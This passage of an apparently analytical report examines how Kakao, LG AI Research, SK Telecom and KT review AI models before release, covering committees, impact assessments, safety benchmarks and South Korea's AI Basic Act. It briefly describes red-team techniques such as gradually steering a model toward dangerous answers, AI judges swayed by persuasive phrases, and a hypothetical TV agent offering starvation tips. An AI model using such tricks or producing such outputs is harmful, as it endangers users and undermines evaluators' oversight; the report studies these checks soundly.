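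The subcommittee keeps the checklists that affiliates submit, so Kakao could easily publish better figures: how many checklists it received, how many launches changed as a result and how many chief executives signed despite an unresolved risk. Kakao already reports results for its comment filter. It found that the number of news comments deleted after user reports fell by 94.7 percent between late 2020, when it introduced the filter, and 2023.

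### The outside advisers

In July 2026 Kakao announced a panel of seven outside experts to advise the subcommittee (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*). The members include Kim Myung-ju, who runs South Korea's AI Safety Research Institute, and Jeong Byung-soo, who heads a UNICEF centre. The other five are academics: Lee Sang-wook (philosophy) and Yoo Jae-yeon (social innovation) at Hanyang University, Lee Min-seok (software college) and Lee Won-tae at Kookmin University, and Byun Soon-yong (ethics education) at Seoul National University of Education.

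The panel first met in June and held its first regular meeting on 29 July. Its task is to discuss Kakao's ethical standards, including how they should address AI agents and the AI Basic Act. Kakao has not asked it to review particular products. An adviser could persuade Kakao to write a stricter rule on what assistants may do with private notes, but might never hear that an assistant had failed a test.

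The members don't work for Kakao, but some have earlier ties to the company. Byun helped write the principle on dependence on AI, according to Kakao (2024), and may be inclined to defend it. Kim's institute has had a cooperation agreement with Kakao and other organisations since November 2024. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and people who already know Kakao's policies can give more specific advice.

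Kakao says it will reflect the panel's recommendations in its internal AI policies and make the related activities public. It has not promised to answer each recommendation or to explain why it rejected one. The panel can therefore only advise, and the subcommittee it advises does not approve launches. Requiring Kakao to publish a written reply to each recommendation would add little work and would let outsiders see which advice it had rejected.

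## LG AI Research's ethics committee and its accountability reports

LG AI Research counts the risks its project teams find each year, as well as its activities, and publishes the share of planned remedies the teams carried out, whereas Kakao's ethics reports mostly count activities. Outsiders can use LG's figures to work out how many risks were still open when projects ended. A committee of executives makes LG AI Research's final decisions on ethical issues, but the organization has not published a rule that holds back a release while a risk is open.

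### Who decides

LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025*, published on 19 February 2026, includes a chart of the bodies involved in the institute's AI ethics work, with the AI Ethics Committee at the top. The committee is made up of institute executives, who set the direction of the work, review ethical issues and make the final decisions on them. The AI Ethics Office, a team of specialists, runs the risk assessments, follows AI policy worldwide and trains staff.

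In 2025 the institute added an AI Safety Task Force to work on its EXAONE models and ChatEXAONE service. Ethics officers on the task force set standards, researchers turn them into technical measures, and service managers report risks that users might face. This arrangement is good for repairing faults because it includes the people who understand the model. It is less useful for deciding whether the repaired model is safe enough, since some members would be judging their own work.

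A task force can also be temporary. Asia Business Daily's *LG Partners with UNESCO to Collaborate on AI Ethics Implementation* reports that LG AI Research set up an earlier one, the AI Ethics Check Task Force, in 2022. That task force does not appear in the new chart.

Two more bodies cover the whole LG Group. Ethics officers from the main affiliates meet every quarter in the AI Ethics Working Group to compare problems and look for joint solutions, much as Kakao's affiliates do every month. LG AI Research describes the working group's role as consultation, so the working group probably cannot stop the institute from releasing a model. An AI Council at the level of the group's technology chiefs sits above the working group, but the chart lists no tasks for it.

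The chart shows no outside member on any of these bodies, and no board of directors. The licences for the EXAONE models name a company, LG Management Development Institute, as licensor. Its directors may well discuss AI, but the chart shows no role for them in a dispute about safety. If the task force and the executives disagreed about a model, the executives would make the final decision.

The chart doesn't name the executives either. Lim Woo-hyung, one of the institute's two heads, has publicly set January 2027 as the target for its next large model. If Lim sits on the committee, a proposal to delay that model would go to someone who had publicly committed to that target.

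### The five stages of the impact assessment

Most concerns should come up well below the committee, in the AI Ethical Impact Assessment. LG AI Research tried out the assessment in 2022 and 2023 and has applied it to all its projects since 2024, according to its *AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2*. Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reports that the assessment is compulsory.

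Suppose a team is adapting a model to help officials review new drugs, and its training data includes few studies of children. The team would go through five stages:

1. **Characteristic analysis:** The team answers a survey about the project, which gives a first estimate of its risks.
2. **Risk identification:** It turns specific problems into risk scenarios. Here, the model might overlook a side effect that occurs mainly in children.
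3. **Mitigation:** It chooses a measure against each risk, such as adding more studies of children to the data.
4. **Priority and assignment:** It ranks the measures and gives each one a deadline and a person responsible.
5. **Verification:** At the end of the project, someone checks whether each measure is in place and records the result.

LG AI Research's *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released* describes an earlier version with three steps, which began with experts from various fields reviewing each AI task. A survey is quicker and makes developers think about the problem themselves. But developers who don't know that a drug can affect children differently may miss the gap in their data, which an outside expert might spot immediately.

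The four priority levels are P0 (highest), P1 (high), P2 (medium to long term) and P3 (optional). The ranking reflects both how serious a problem is and how hard it is to solve. That makes sense for planning work, but it makes the levels an uncertain guide to danger. For example, the team might give a serious risk a P2 if the missing studies would take two years to collect.

The final check has only two results, "implemented" and "not implemented". A team that added ten studies of children would have implemented its measure, even if the model still overlooked the side effect. LG AI Research does not list among the stages a second test of the model, which would be needed to find out whether it did.

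### What happened to the 219 risks

In 2025, teams assessed about 60 projects and found 219 risks. LG AI Research reports that they had carried out 82.19 percent of the measures to address them by the end of the projects, which corresponds to 180 of 219 and leaves about 39 risks open. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages the institute publishes for each kind of risk.

| Kind of risk | Risks found | Measures carried out | Still open |
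|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 112 | 19 |
| System | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Model | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Stakeholders | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 219 | 180 | 39 |

The most common data problem was data that did not represent everyone or everything it should, as in the drug example. Copyright and careless data preparation came next. Most system risks concerned unclear responsibilities between LG AI Research and its partners, and most stakeholder risks arose because a team had not defined who would use its product.

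LG AI Research says the items remain open because some projects were postponed, some measures moved to a later phase, and others were due in a continuing or follow-up project. It says it has linked all the open items to future projects. Postponing a project is reassuring, since a postponed drug model can't give anyone misleading results. The other two reasons are less reassuring, because officials might already be using the model from the first phase while the team waits for the second.

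LG AI Research has not published the priority levels of the 39, so they could all be optional improvements or include several P0 items.

The year before, the institute assessed more than 70 projects, found 229 risks and carried out 81 percent of the measures, which left about 44 risks open. Teams found slightly more risks per project in 2025 (about 3.7, up from 3.3), and in both years they left about six risks open for every ten projects. The share of measures carried out rose from 81 to 82 percent, which is too small a change to show that the process improved.

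The mix of risks changed more. Data problems rose from 46 to 60 percent of the total, and unclear responsibilities from 8 to 14 percent. LG AI Research attributes the second increase to its growing number of outside partnerships. Its remedies included defining each partner's role and holding regular progress meetings. Meetings are easy to document but are weak evidence that the partners now know who must act when the model fails.

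Other publications have made the results sound better than they were. Asia Business Daily wrote that LG AI Research had identified and addressed 229 risks in 2024, although LG AI Research acknowledged that it had not resolved all of them. IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* refers to "closing about 82%" of the 2025 risks, but the figure counts measures that teams carried out, whether or not they worked. The association is also not independent of LG AI Research, which is an authorised assessor in its AI ethics certification programme.

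### Whether an open P0 item stops a release

LG AI Research does not say whether it can release a model with an open P0 item. The fifth stage ends with a record of what the team did, and no release decision follows. The drug team could miss its deadline, enter "not implemented" and deliver the model to the officials without breaking any published rule.

The Ethics Committee could presumably stop the delivery if it knew about the problem. But the institute has not published a rule that sends overdue P0 items to the committee, so someone would have to decide to escalate it. The assessment comes closest to requiring a fix, because it obliges a team to choose a measure and a deadline, but that obligation is limited if the team can move the fix to a later project.

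LG U+, the group's telecommunications operator, has a clearer procedure than LG AI Research. It rates the risk of each AI service, goes through a 40-item checklist and has a red team attack the service. Reviewers then examine the results and either approve the service or ask for fixes. LG AI Research describes this procedure in the same document as its own assessment, which has no approval step. However, the LG U+ committee that was to make final decisions on AI ethics was not yet operating, so this procedure, too, had not been tested in a serious dispute.

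LG AI Research exercises its firmest authority over training data. Its software agent EXAONE Nexus traces where a dataset came from, checks it against 18 legal risk indicators and assigns it one of seven grades. Human lawyers then make the final judgement on the legal risks. Of 2,852 public datasets whose licences seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 proved usable for training a commercial model. Many of the others contained material copied from the web without permission.

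This is better evidence of a working control than the 82 percent figure because it includes many rejections. The control also protects LG AI Research from lawsuits, so the business has a strong reason to accept the lawyers' verdict. A safety reviewer who wanted to hold back a popular model would have a harder time persuading the company.

### The taxonomy and the safety benchmark

Besides the impact assessment, which covers projects, LG AI Research checks what a model writes against the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT), a list of 226 risks it developed in 2025. Of these, 55 concern human life and rights, 75 social order, 60 sensitive Korean subjects and 36 future dangers such as loss of control over AI. Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that violates even one counts as inappropriate.

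One of the Korean risks is prejudice against people who have fled North Korea. A test question assumes that they were never really South Korean citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. A model fails if it accepts that assumption, because these people are citizens with equal rights under the constitution. A foreign developer could easily miss this kind of error, which is a good reason to have a Korean list of risks.

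The institute's benchmark, KGC-Safety, has ten questions for each of the 226 risks, or 2,260 in all. Some are straightforward, and others use tricks, several turns of conversation or another language. A small OpenAI model uses the criteria to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for K-EXAONE, the 236-billion-parameter model that LG AI Research released in January 2026. The model answered 96.1 percent of the questions safely when it reasoned before answering, and 88.4 percent when it did not, which leaves about 260 unsafe answers without reasoning.

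LG AI Research presents KGC-Safety as "independent validation" of its safety work, which overstates the test's independence. The lab wrote the list of risks, had red teams attack the model using that list, trained the model on the failures and then tested it on questions from the same list. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a high score mainly shows that the model learned what the lab wanted to teach it. It is much weaker evidence about dangers missing from the list.

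K-EXAONE did worse on an outside benchmark, WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that try to trick models into harmful answers. It scored 89.9, well behind the 98.2 of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On KGC-Safety, the institute's own test, K-EXAONE scored 96.1 and the OpenAI model 92.5. K-EXAONE may be better on Korean subjects, but a reviewer who saw only the KGC-Safety results would overestimate how well it resists tricks in general.

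The automated judge is another possible weakness. Researchers at LG AI Research found that AI judges scored wrong mathematical solutions up to 8 percent higher on average when the text included a persuasive phrase, such as a claim that the approach had already proved correct. Safety judgements may not have the same fault, but it would be worth having people check a sample of them.

### What review K-EXAONE had before publication

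Internal staff and outside specialists ran red-team attacks on K-EXAONE in six languages. One technique was to start with harmless questions and gradually lead the model towards a dangerous answer. The attacks revealed kinds of risk that were not yet on the list, and LG AI Research added them. Compliance reviews covered data collection and training. Every project must go through the impact assessment, so K-EXAONE should have too.

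Outsiders cannot tell how these checks led to a decision to publish. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* does not mention a committee, a pass mark or an approval. LG AI Research has not said whether the outside specialists attacked the final version or an earlier one, or whether anyone asked for more time. The Ethics Committee may have discussed the release at length or left the decision to the managers of the model project.

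LG AI Research published EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, and people downloaded the 32-billion-parameter version more than 500,000 times within two weeks. When the institute later tested that version on KGC-Safety, it scored 58.0, meaning that more than four in ten of its answers were unsafe by the institute's own criteria. The benchmark was probably not ready when the model came out, so the score does not prove that anyone ignored a warning. By then, however, LG AI Research could correct the fault only in later models.

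LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, the download page for K-EXAONE's successor, gives the first model a score of only 60.9 on ROK-Fortress, a benchmark for geopolitically sensitive subjects. The first model had been available to download for about six months when that page was published. The successor scored 89.5 on ROK-Fortress and 99.8 on KGC-Safety. Because 99.8 leaves so little room for improvement, KGC-Safety is now of little use for distinguishing a safe new model from a slightly less safe one.

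EXAONE 4.5, the institute's first open-weight model that reads images as well as text, came out between these two releases. *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2026) lists results for subjects such as mathematics, charts and Korean culture, but none for safety. The institute trained the model partly for safety and may have tested it without publishing the scores, but those scores would be useful to the two ministries that use the model.

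Licences give LG AI Research a little control over its models after publication. The EXAONE 4.5 licence allows only research and education, and users who break its rules must delete their copies and confirm this in writing. The first K-EXAONE licence also banned harmful uses. It called the permission "irrevocable", but another clause let the licensor end it after a breach. K-EXAONE 2.0 has the Apache 2.0 licence, 권 and 서 reported. This standard licence does not list forbidden uses. Someone who wants to use a model for a crime is unlikely to obey such a list, so the change matters more for law-abiding companies, which lose a clear statement of what they should not do.

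On 9 November 2026 LG AI Research began offering K-EXAONE 2.5 free through its own platform, where users send requests to the model without receiving its weights. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) described it as a version for checking new training methods before the next large model. Introducing a model through a hosted service is safer than publishing its weights immediately, because the institute can switch the service off and repair the model if users discover a serious fault. The institute could routinely require a few months of such use before it publishes any weights.

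The trial would be especially useful for K-EXAONE 2.5 because the institute has improved the model's ability to plan and use tools. KGC-Safety evaluates what a model writes, so it may miss a model that deletes the wrong files while giving polite answers.

### What accountability reporting adds

Accountability reporting means regularly publishing what an organisation did to keep its promises and where it fell short, so that outsiders can judge it. LG AI Research defines accountability as acting responsibly and explaining its actions openly. Its February 2026 report was its third.

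The AI Ethics Office has no stated power to stop a release, but the reports give it useful leverage. If a team wants to leave a difficult item open, the office can point out that doing so will lower a figure the institute publishes every year. A sudden drop from 82 to 60 percent would be hard to explain to journalists and customers.

LG AI Research also deserves credit for publishing criticism from its own staff. In spring 2025 it interviewed nine employees from research, service planning and management. They thought the assessment was necessary, but asked whether the institute was holding itself to stricter standards than the law required. Some saw safety and performance as competing aims. Researchers who had used the assessment complained of ambiguous questions and wanted space to explain their answers. One employee hoped the assessment would become a practical tool "rather than just a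 formality to complete".

These comments are more informative than the report's high ratings, because a company has little reason to invent them. They also suggest that the Ethics Office has limited influence over busy researchers, some of whom may fill in the survey mainly to get it over with.

However, a public target can backfire, because the easiest way to raise the 82 percent figure is to choose easy measures or leave a difficult risk off the list. A team that recorded a problem it could not yet solve would make the institute look worse than if it had missed the problem. Publishing the number of open items at each priority level would reduce this temptation, since completing a few more optional items would bring little benefit.

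Annual reports also come too late to affect most releases. LG AI Research released K-EXAONE in January 2026 and published its report on 2025 the following month. By then, a reader worried by the 39 open risks could only ask about the next model. Because the institute writes the reports itself, it chooses which figures to include, and it has published no count of releases that a reviewer delayed.

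The most useful addition would be a short statement with each new model. It could list the P0 items still open at release and name the executive who accepted them. The institute already collects most of this information in the fourth and fifth stages.

### Two tracks from 2026

LG AI Research planned to split the assessment into two tracks from 2026, partly in response to the staff interviews and partly to match the AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act. High-risk and high-impact projects would get a stricter assessment, and ordinary research and small improvements a shorter one.

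The plan would free specialists from questioning teams about minor changes to a search tool, leaving more time for the drug model. Researchers may also take the survey more seriously if they see it only when the stakes are high. Much depends on who chooses the track, because a team with a tight deadline would prefer the short one. The institute has not said who makes that choice, or whether the stricter track will include approval before release.

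Open-weight models could easily be assigned to the wrong track. A general model has no specific application when its developers publish it, so it may look like ordinary research. The staff who proposed two tracks wanted the stricter checks to happen when a service reaches customers. That would be early enough for a service the institute runs itself, but too late for a model whose weights are already public.

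LG AI Research could avoid this by putting every open-weight release on the stricter track, whatever its intended use. The next release will test the new system under pressure. Lim wants the third model in the government's programme to match the world's leading models, and the January target leaves little time to argue over an unresolved P0 item.

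## Review before launch at SK Telecom and KT

SK Telecom and KT both review their AI before launch. KT has also published a rule, which LG AI Research lacks, that a high-risk release must wait until it is safe enough. After serious cyberattacks, SK Telecom replaced its chief executive in October 2025 and KT did the same in March 2026. SK Telecom's new chief executive was the executive who had built its review, while the executive who led KT's review left. The changes that followed at the two companies give some idea of how far a safety review depends on the person in charge of it.

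### How SK Telecom's portal works

SK Telecom formed a task force in January 2024 under Jung Jai-hun, then head of external relations and legal affairs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Forms Dedicated Team and Advisory Panel*. Two months later it published its AI principles under the name T.H.E. AI, short for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics AI". In October 2024 it turned the principles into a code of conduct, wrote the code into company regulations and had all employees pledge to follow it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Establishment of a Code of Conduct Specifying SKT AI Governance*.

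An employee who ignores the code therefore breaks a company rule. But the code contains broad aims, such as AI that works without bias for all users. Managers would not admit to ignoring that aim, and few services fully achieve it. SK Telecom's AI Governance Portal, an internal system launched on 2 September 2025, turns the code's principles into questions about a particular service.

One such service is the scam detector in A-dot, SK Telecom's assistant app, which looks for signs that a caller is a fraudster. The Asia Business Daily's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'* describes a review that would go roughly like this:

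1. **Self-assessment:** The business team works through more than 60 checklist items on reliability, diversity and inclusion, transparency of decisions, and ethical responsibility. For the detector, one item might be whether it protects all groups of customers equally well.
2. **Second review:** The AI Governance Team and a red team, with experts in technology, services and governance, examine the result. They comment on technical defects and on problems such as copyright and biased answers.
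3. **Improvements:** The red team analyses the service's weaknesses and may require the business team to act on the risks it finds.

The review covers planning, development and testing, then incidents and improvements after launch. Staff can see the results on a dashboard. The checklists vary with a service's risk level, but the public descriptions don't explain who sets that level.

### What a self-assessment can miss

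Asking the business team first makes sense, because a good question may prompt the team to run a test it had not thought of. The portal's checklist is also much more detailed than the seven essential matters that Kakao's affiliates must consider.

Honest mistakes are probably a greater danger than dishonest answers. The scam detector's developers might have tested it on recordings of men and women of different ages, all speaking standard Seoul Korean. They could then report in good faith that it works equally well for everyone, even if it often missed scams when the caller had a strong regional accent.

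The red team might find the gap, but it analyses weaknesses based on the business team's assessment. If the business team answered confidently about customer groups, the red team would have a reason to spend its time elsewhere. SK Telecom could reduce this problem by having the red team test a few services each year before it reads anyone's answers. That would take more work than checking a form, so it would suit services such as the scam detector, where a mistake could cost a customer their savings.

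The portal may also not cover some of SK Telecom's most consequential releases. SK Telecom describes the portal as a system for AI services, but the company also publishes open-weight models such as A.X K2, which it cannot take back once they are released. It may still review these models, either through the portal or through a separate process.

### Whether a launch waits for the red team

The red team can require a fix, which puts it above an advisory body on the scale of release authority set out earlier. SK Telecom has not said that a launch must wait until the red team has checked the fix, or that anyone in the review can refuse a launch.

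Suppose the red team finds the problem with accents two weeks before launch and asks for more training recordings. The business team could agree, launch on time and collect the recordings afterwards. This would look normal on the dashboard, because the portal also tracks improvements to services already in use.

Launching a detector that misses some scams might be the right decision, since it still catches others and delay leaves customers without it. SK Telecom could launch it with a clear warning and repair it later. But the business team that wants the launch should not be the only one to weigh those benefits against the harm, and the published procedure does not prevent it from doing so alone.

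The reviewers also work for a company that is trying to move quickly. In September 2025, the month it introduced the portal, SK Telecom gathered its AI work into an internal company called AI CIC. On 31 October it appointed two joint heads, and The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Appoints Yoo Kyungsang and Jung Seokgeun, Former Google and Naver Executives* described the aims as a rapid push in AI and simpler reporting procedures. Simpler reporting makes it harder to ask for an extra round of testing, though it doesn't necessarily weaken safety review.

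### From governance officer to chief executive

SK Telecom first put its AI governance organisation under Jung as Chief Governance Officer, and he still ran it when the portal opened. On 30 October 2025 SK Group named him chief executive of SK Telecom to replace Ryu Young-sang, who stepped down to take responsibility for the hacking incident, according to Financial News' *16 Executives Appointed Including SK Telecom* (2025). Jung is a former presiding judge, and the company credited him with having "spearheaded" its AI governance, Bizhankook reported.

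Jung's promotion should help the reviewers in some ways. They do not have to explain the portal to the chief executive, and a business head would be unwise to dismiss it as paperwork. But Jung is now responsible for sales as well. According to Commsrisk, he is overseeing SK Telecom's reorganization into seven business units, four of which will pursue growth from AI. If he argued for delaying one of their products, he would now have to make up the lost revenue, which he did not have to do as Chief Governance Officer.

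SK Telecom's chief privacy officer, Cha Ho-beom, has overseen its AI governance since December 2025. The company wanted to connect AI governance more closely with protecting users' privacy, DigitalToday reported. Cha had already presented the governance system to United Nations human rights officials in autumn 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Introduction and Discussion of SK Telecom’s Proprietary AI Governance Principles*.

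A privacy officer's warnings probably carry unusual weight at SK Telecom now. Commsrisk reports that after the breach, the company set aside 700 billion won to improve security over five years and spent another 500 billion on gifts to keep its customers. If Cha warned that A-dot's call summaries might leak, few executives would want to overrule him. A warning about the detector's trouble with accents might carry less weight, because the problem has little to do with privacy and could seem minor compared with another possible data leak. Cha also has two large jobs, and Jung held the rank of president when he ran AI governance.

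SK Telecom's board has an ESG Committee of three independent directors. A chart in the company's sustainability report for 2025 places the chief executive below this committee, and the head of the General Counsel Center below the chief executive. It lists AI governance under the head of the General Counsel Center, alongside compliance and ethical management. Cha may therefore report to the general counsel, or the two may share the work.

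SK Telecom writes in one passage that the committee approves key sustainability issues, and in another that it reviews and advises. In either role, the directors could discuss an AI policy or a serious incident, but they would not be approving launches. The company does not describe a way for the red team to reach the directors if Jung decides against the team.

### KT's rule for postponing a release

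KT set up its Responsible AI Center in April 2024, a month after adopting five principles: accountability, sustainability, transparency, reliability and inclusivity. That October, the centre published a report on its work. KT wrote that if a model or service has a high risk and a high potential for misuse, "the release will be postponed" until the company has reduced the risks and the system is sufficiently safe. The pledge KT had signed in Seoul did not require this.

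In its next sustainability report, KT (2025) requires measures when either the risk or the potential for misuse is high, whereas the earlier text required them only when both were high. KT removed the word "postponed" but still launches models and services "only when they are deemed sufficiently safe", which has the same effect if managers follow it. Managers must also repeat the impact assessment after launch if people use a service in unintended ways or the system changes.

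KT's Genie TV has an AI agent that helps viewers find something to watch. Suppose a tester posing as a teenager asks for films about losing weight fast, and the agent adds tips on starving without anyone noticing. Most people would call that a high risk. Under the rule, KT should hold the agent back until it fixes the fault, even if the marketing campaign has already begun.

An employee could cite this rule in an argument with the head of the television business, but SK Telecom's reviewers cannot use their published procedure this way. The rule's effect still depends largely on who decides that the agent has become "sufficiently safe".

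### Who decides at KT

KT's management examines the remaining risks and test results before each launch and decides whether to go ahead. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, interviewed Bae Soon-min, then KT's Chief Responsible AI Officer, for *Advancing Responsible AI*. Bae called the body that makes this decision the Deployment Safety Board and said it included top executives.

Bae said that every product must have its own responsible-AI officer. The product must go through an impact assessment and a safety evaluation before it reaches the board, and staff document each step. The Genie TV team would therefore have to present its bad result in writing to people senior enough to stop the launch. This is a strength because executives who approve a known fault cannot later claim that nobody told them. But neither KT nor Bae has explained whether one objection is enough to hold a product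 or whether the executives can outvote the safety specialists.

The claim that Bae personally had real power comes from GSMA. Its *Executive Sponsorship* says the new post, which KT created in 2024, provided "genuine AI decision-making authority". A separate GSMA case study credited the post with "genuine operational authority", but described an officer who coordinates and guides AI projects and can influence their outcome, none of which requires the power to stop a project. Neither article gives an example of a launch that Bae delayed, and GSMA was presenting KT as a model user of GSMA's own Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap. The articles are good evidence that Bae took part in important decisions, but much weaker evidence that she could block one alone.

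Bae also directed KT's AI Future Lab, so she was responsible for both research and safety, as Ha Jung-woo had been at Naver. The centre was part of KT's Tech. Innovation Group, so a serious objection might delay the work of close colleagues, or even Bae's own.

KT also has an advisory committee of academics, start-ups and industry experts, whose outside view may help the company notice harms that telecoms engineers overlook. KT says this committee gives advice and the ESG Committee of its board receives reports on key matters, so neither appears to have a say in whether the Genie TV agent launches.

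KT's staff chose the company's maturity scores, much as SK Telecom's business teams answer their own checklist. GSMA describes its maturity tool as a self-assessment for a company's internal use. When DigitalToday reported early in 2026 that KT had achieved the top grade, it described GSMA as the evaluator, rating companies in four stages.

The exercise was still useful. Discussions among evaluators from several departments led KT to make AI ethics training compulsory and tighten its requirements for partner companies. KT rated its executive leadership at the top level but its risk strategy one level lower. Bae said that to raise the lower rating, KT would have to prove that its safeguards work in many situations over time.

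### The evidence behind a KT decision

KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), which the centre last revised on 19 March 2026, explains how staff produce the test results. They sort risks into eleven categories, including violence, self-harm, privacy and chatbots that claim to have feelings. They rate the severity of each answer from 0 to 3, and only 0 counts as safe. They rate red-team attacks from 0 to 7 by how far each one succeeded.

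Several evaluators judge the same answer independently, and KT checks their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. It compares how often the evaluators agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the human evaluators agreed 90 percent of the time and chance alone would have produced 60 percent agreement, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. KT treats 0.75 as the minimum and has people evaluate the answers again if kappa falls below it. Two language models then evaluate the answers too, and KT's own experts compare the models' evaluations with the human ones.

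KT calculates two main results: the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, and the share of harmless requests that it answers properly instead of refusing. The second helps detect models that avoid harm by refusing too much. For example, the Genie TV team could stop the starvation tips by making its agent refuse every question about food, but the agent would then also refuse to help people find cooking shows.

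An executive who sees both figures knows much more than one who sees only a completed checklist, but still has to decide how many failures are acceptable on a television that children use.

KT writes that organisations often see responsible AI as optional and sometimes put it behind performance or deadlines. It adds that even companies that have a framework frequently treat it as a recommendation. KT was describing companies in general, but its own postponement rule would face the same pressure.

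### After 31 March 2026

KT's previous chief executive, Kim Young-seop, took responsibility for a cyber breach by not seeking another term, according to TelecomTV's *KT appoints new CEO, doubles down on AI*. Park Yoon-young succeeded him on 31 March 2026 and immediately reorganised the company. KT said it would cut its executive-level organisation by about 30 percent. It also separated AI research from IT and moved the research into a new AX Future Technology Institute (AX is KT's abbreviation for AI transformation).

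DigitalToday reported that Bae and the chief technology officer, Oh Seung-pil, had left KT. Shin Dong-hoon, who had been chief AI officer and led the development of one of KT's Mi:dm models, had already left in January. KT nominated Choi Jung-kyu, who had led the development of EXAONE at LG AI Research, to head the new institute. DigitalToday's detailed account of the overhaul covered the sales offices, the network, information security and the regional headquarters, but not the Responsible AI Center or Bae's post.

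| | Before the change | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Responsible AI Center | A dedicated responsible-AI organisation was at work in June |
| Chief Responsible AI Officer | Bae Soon-min | No successor named in reports on the overhaul or on KT's later safety work |
| Review before launch | Deployment Safety Board | KT said in July that it was applying its safety policies to services, without mentioning the board |
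| Outside advisory committee | Active in early 2026 | Not mentioned |

The technical work has continued. In June KT and Korea University published KSAFE-MM, a set of 14,135 test items for AI that handles images as well as text. It includes Korean subjects such as fraud against tenants, and the researchers used it to test 12 models. Kim (2026) reported in *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture* that KT's dedicated responsible-AI organisation was leading its work on risk categories and evaluation. KT expects people to use the test items for checks before launch, among other things. Park Jae-hyung, an executive who heads a laboratory in the new institute, spoke for the project.

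Some of the people have also stayed. Wanjin Park, listed directly after Bae in the centre's 2024 report, now works on technology strategy at the institute. In July he presented KT's safety policies and governance at a United Nations event in Geneva. KT said there that it was applying them to services such as the Genie TV agent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Discusses Standards for Responsible AI at UN Event*.

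The specialist staff have therefore probably survived, perhaps under another name, as has some form of review. Bae's post is the least certain to have survived. KT may have left it vacant, given its duties to someone at the institute or abolished it. A laboratory head who took on the duties would have the same double role Bae had.

KT also has more reason to hurry than it did in 2024. It did not pass the preliminary round of the government's foundation-model programme, and it now depends more on selling AI to businesses. But some of these customers may insist on careful testing. Bae argued that clients adopt KT's AI more readily when they know it has strong safeguards. If she was right, the new strategy could strengthen the review, at least for faults that customers know to ask about.

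### How much depends on the person

A change of supervisor does not seem to have interrupted the routine at SK Telecom. In January 2026, weeks after Cha took over, the company upgraded the portal's processes and began a campaign to prepare employees for the AI Basic Act. Business teams that log in still have to assess themselves. Routines built into software and company regulations tend to persist because someone has to make an effort to remove them.

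They are less good at keeping reviewers firm. The red team "may" require improvements, so its members have to choose when to insist. They might insist on the extra recordings for the scam detector if their officer supports them in a dispute. If the officer prefers to avoid quarrels with AI CIC, the same people might write a polite comment instead, and the dashboard would show a completed review either way.

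KT's written rule is stronger, but it also relies on judgement. The executives on the Deployment Safety Board could keep meeting and reading the same kind of report, yet gradually accept weaker fixes because none of them sees objecting as their job. This could happen without any change to the rules, and outsiders, perhaps even the executives themselves, would have trouble noticing it.

Relying on a person still has advantages. Rules take months to write and cannot anticipate every fault, while a respected officer can phone the head of a business, explain why the Genie TV agent is not ready and get another month without invoking any formal power. Jung may well have had that kind of influence as Chief Governance Officer, and Bae may have had it too. But a company cannot pass personal influence on to a successor. Jung is now chief executive, with other responsibilities, and Bae has left KT.

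Two companies over less than a year provide limited evidence, and neither has described a launch that its reviewers delayed under the old officer or the new one. A company can still prepare for an officer's departure by naming a deputy who takes over the same day. It can also require the chief executive to sign personally for any high-risk launch while the post is empty, which would give the chief executive a good reason to fill it.

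## What the AI Basic Act requires inside a company

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves most release decisions to the companies. It does not require any of the six to have a safety committee, and it does not give anyone inside them the right to stop a launch. It mostly requires planning, record-keeping and notices to users. The heaviest duties apply to AI in certain sensitive fields and to extremely large models, and few Korean products seem to belong to either group.

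The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026. An enforcement decree sets details such as thresholds, and the science ministry issues notices and non-binding guidelines. The duties apply to "AI business operators". Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, divides these operators into companies that develop AI and companies that build products or services on another developer's AI. One company can be both.

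| Provision | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28 | Sets up an ethics committee | Encouraged |
| Article 31 | Tells users that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and labels generated content | Required |
| Article 32 | Manages risks, prepares for safety incidents and sends the results to the science minister | Required for AI that meets three conditions |
| Article 33 | Checks in advance whether its AI is high-impact | Required, but asking the ministry to confirm the answer is optional |
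| Article 34 | Plans for risks, explains results, protects users, assigns human oversight and keeps records | Required for high-impact AI |
| Article 35 | Assesses the effect on people's basic rights before launch | Encouraged for high-impact AI |

Article 31, which requires labels, affects the most products because all six companies work with generative AI. A missing label could delay a launch for a few days while engineers add it. But a correctly labelled writing assistant can still compose threats, so the article gives little help to a reviewer who objects to a launch on safety grounds.

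### The committees that the Act encourages

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the heading of Article 28 as "private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that companies may set one up to help them follow the national AI ethics principles. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law by the American research centre CSET, also describes the committees as something the law encourages.

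The AI Basic Act does not require a company to have a safety committee, and a company that has one must decide for itself how much weight the committee's objections carry. KakaoBank's own policy, adopted more than two years before the Act took effect, requires a senior officer to approve high-risk models.

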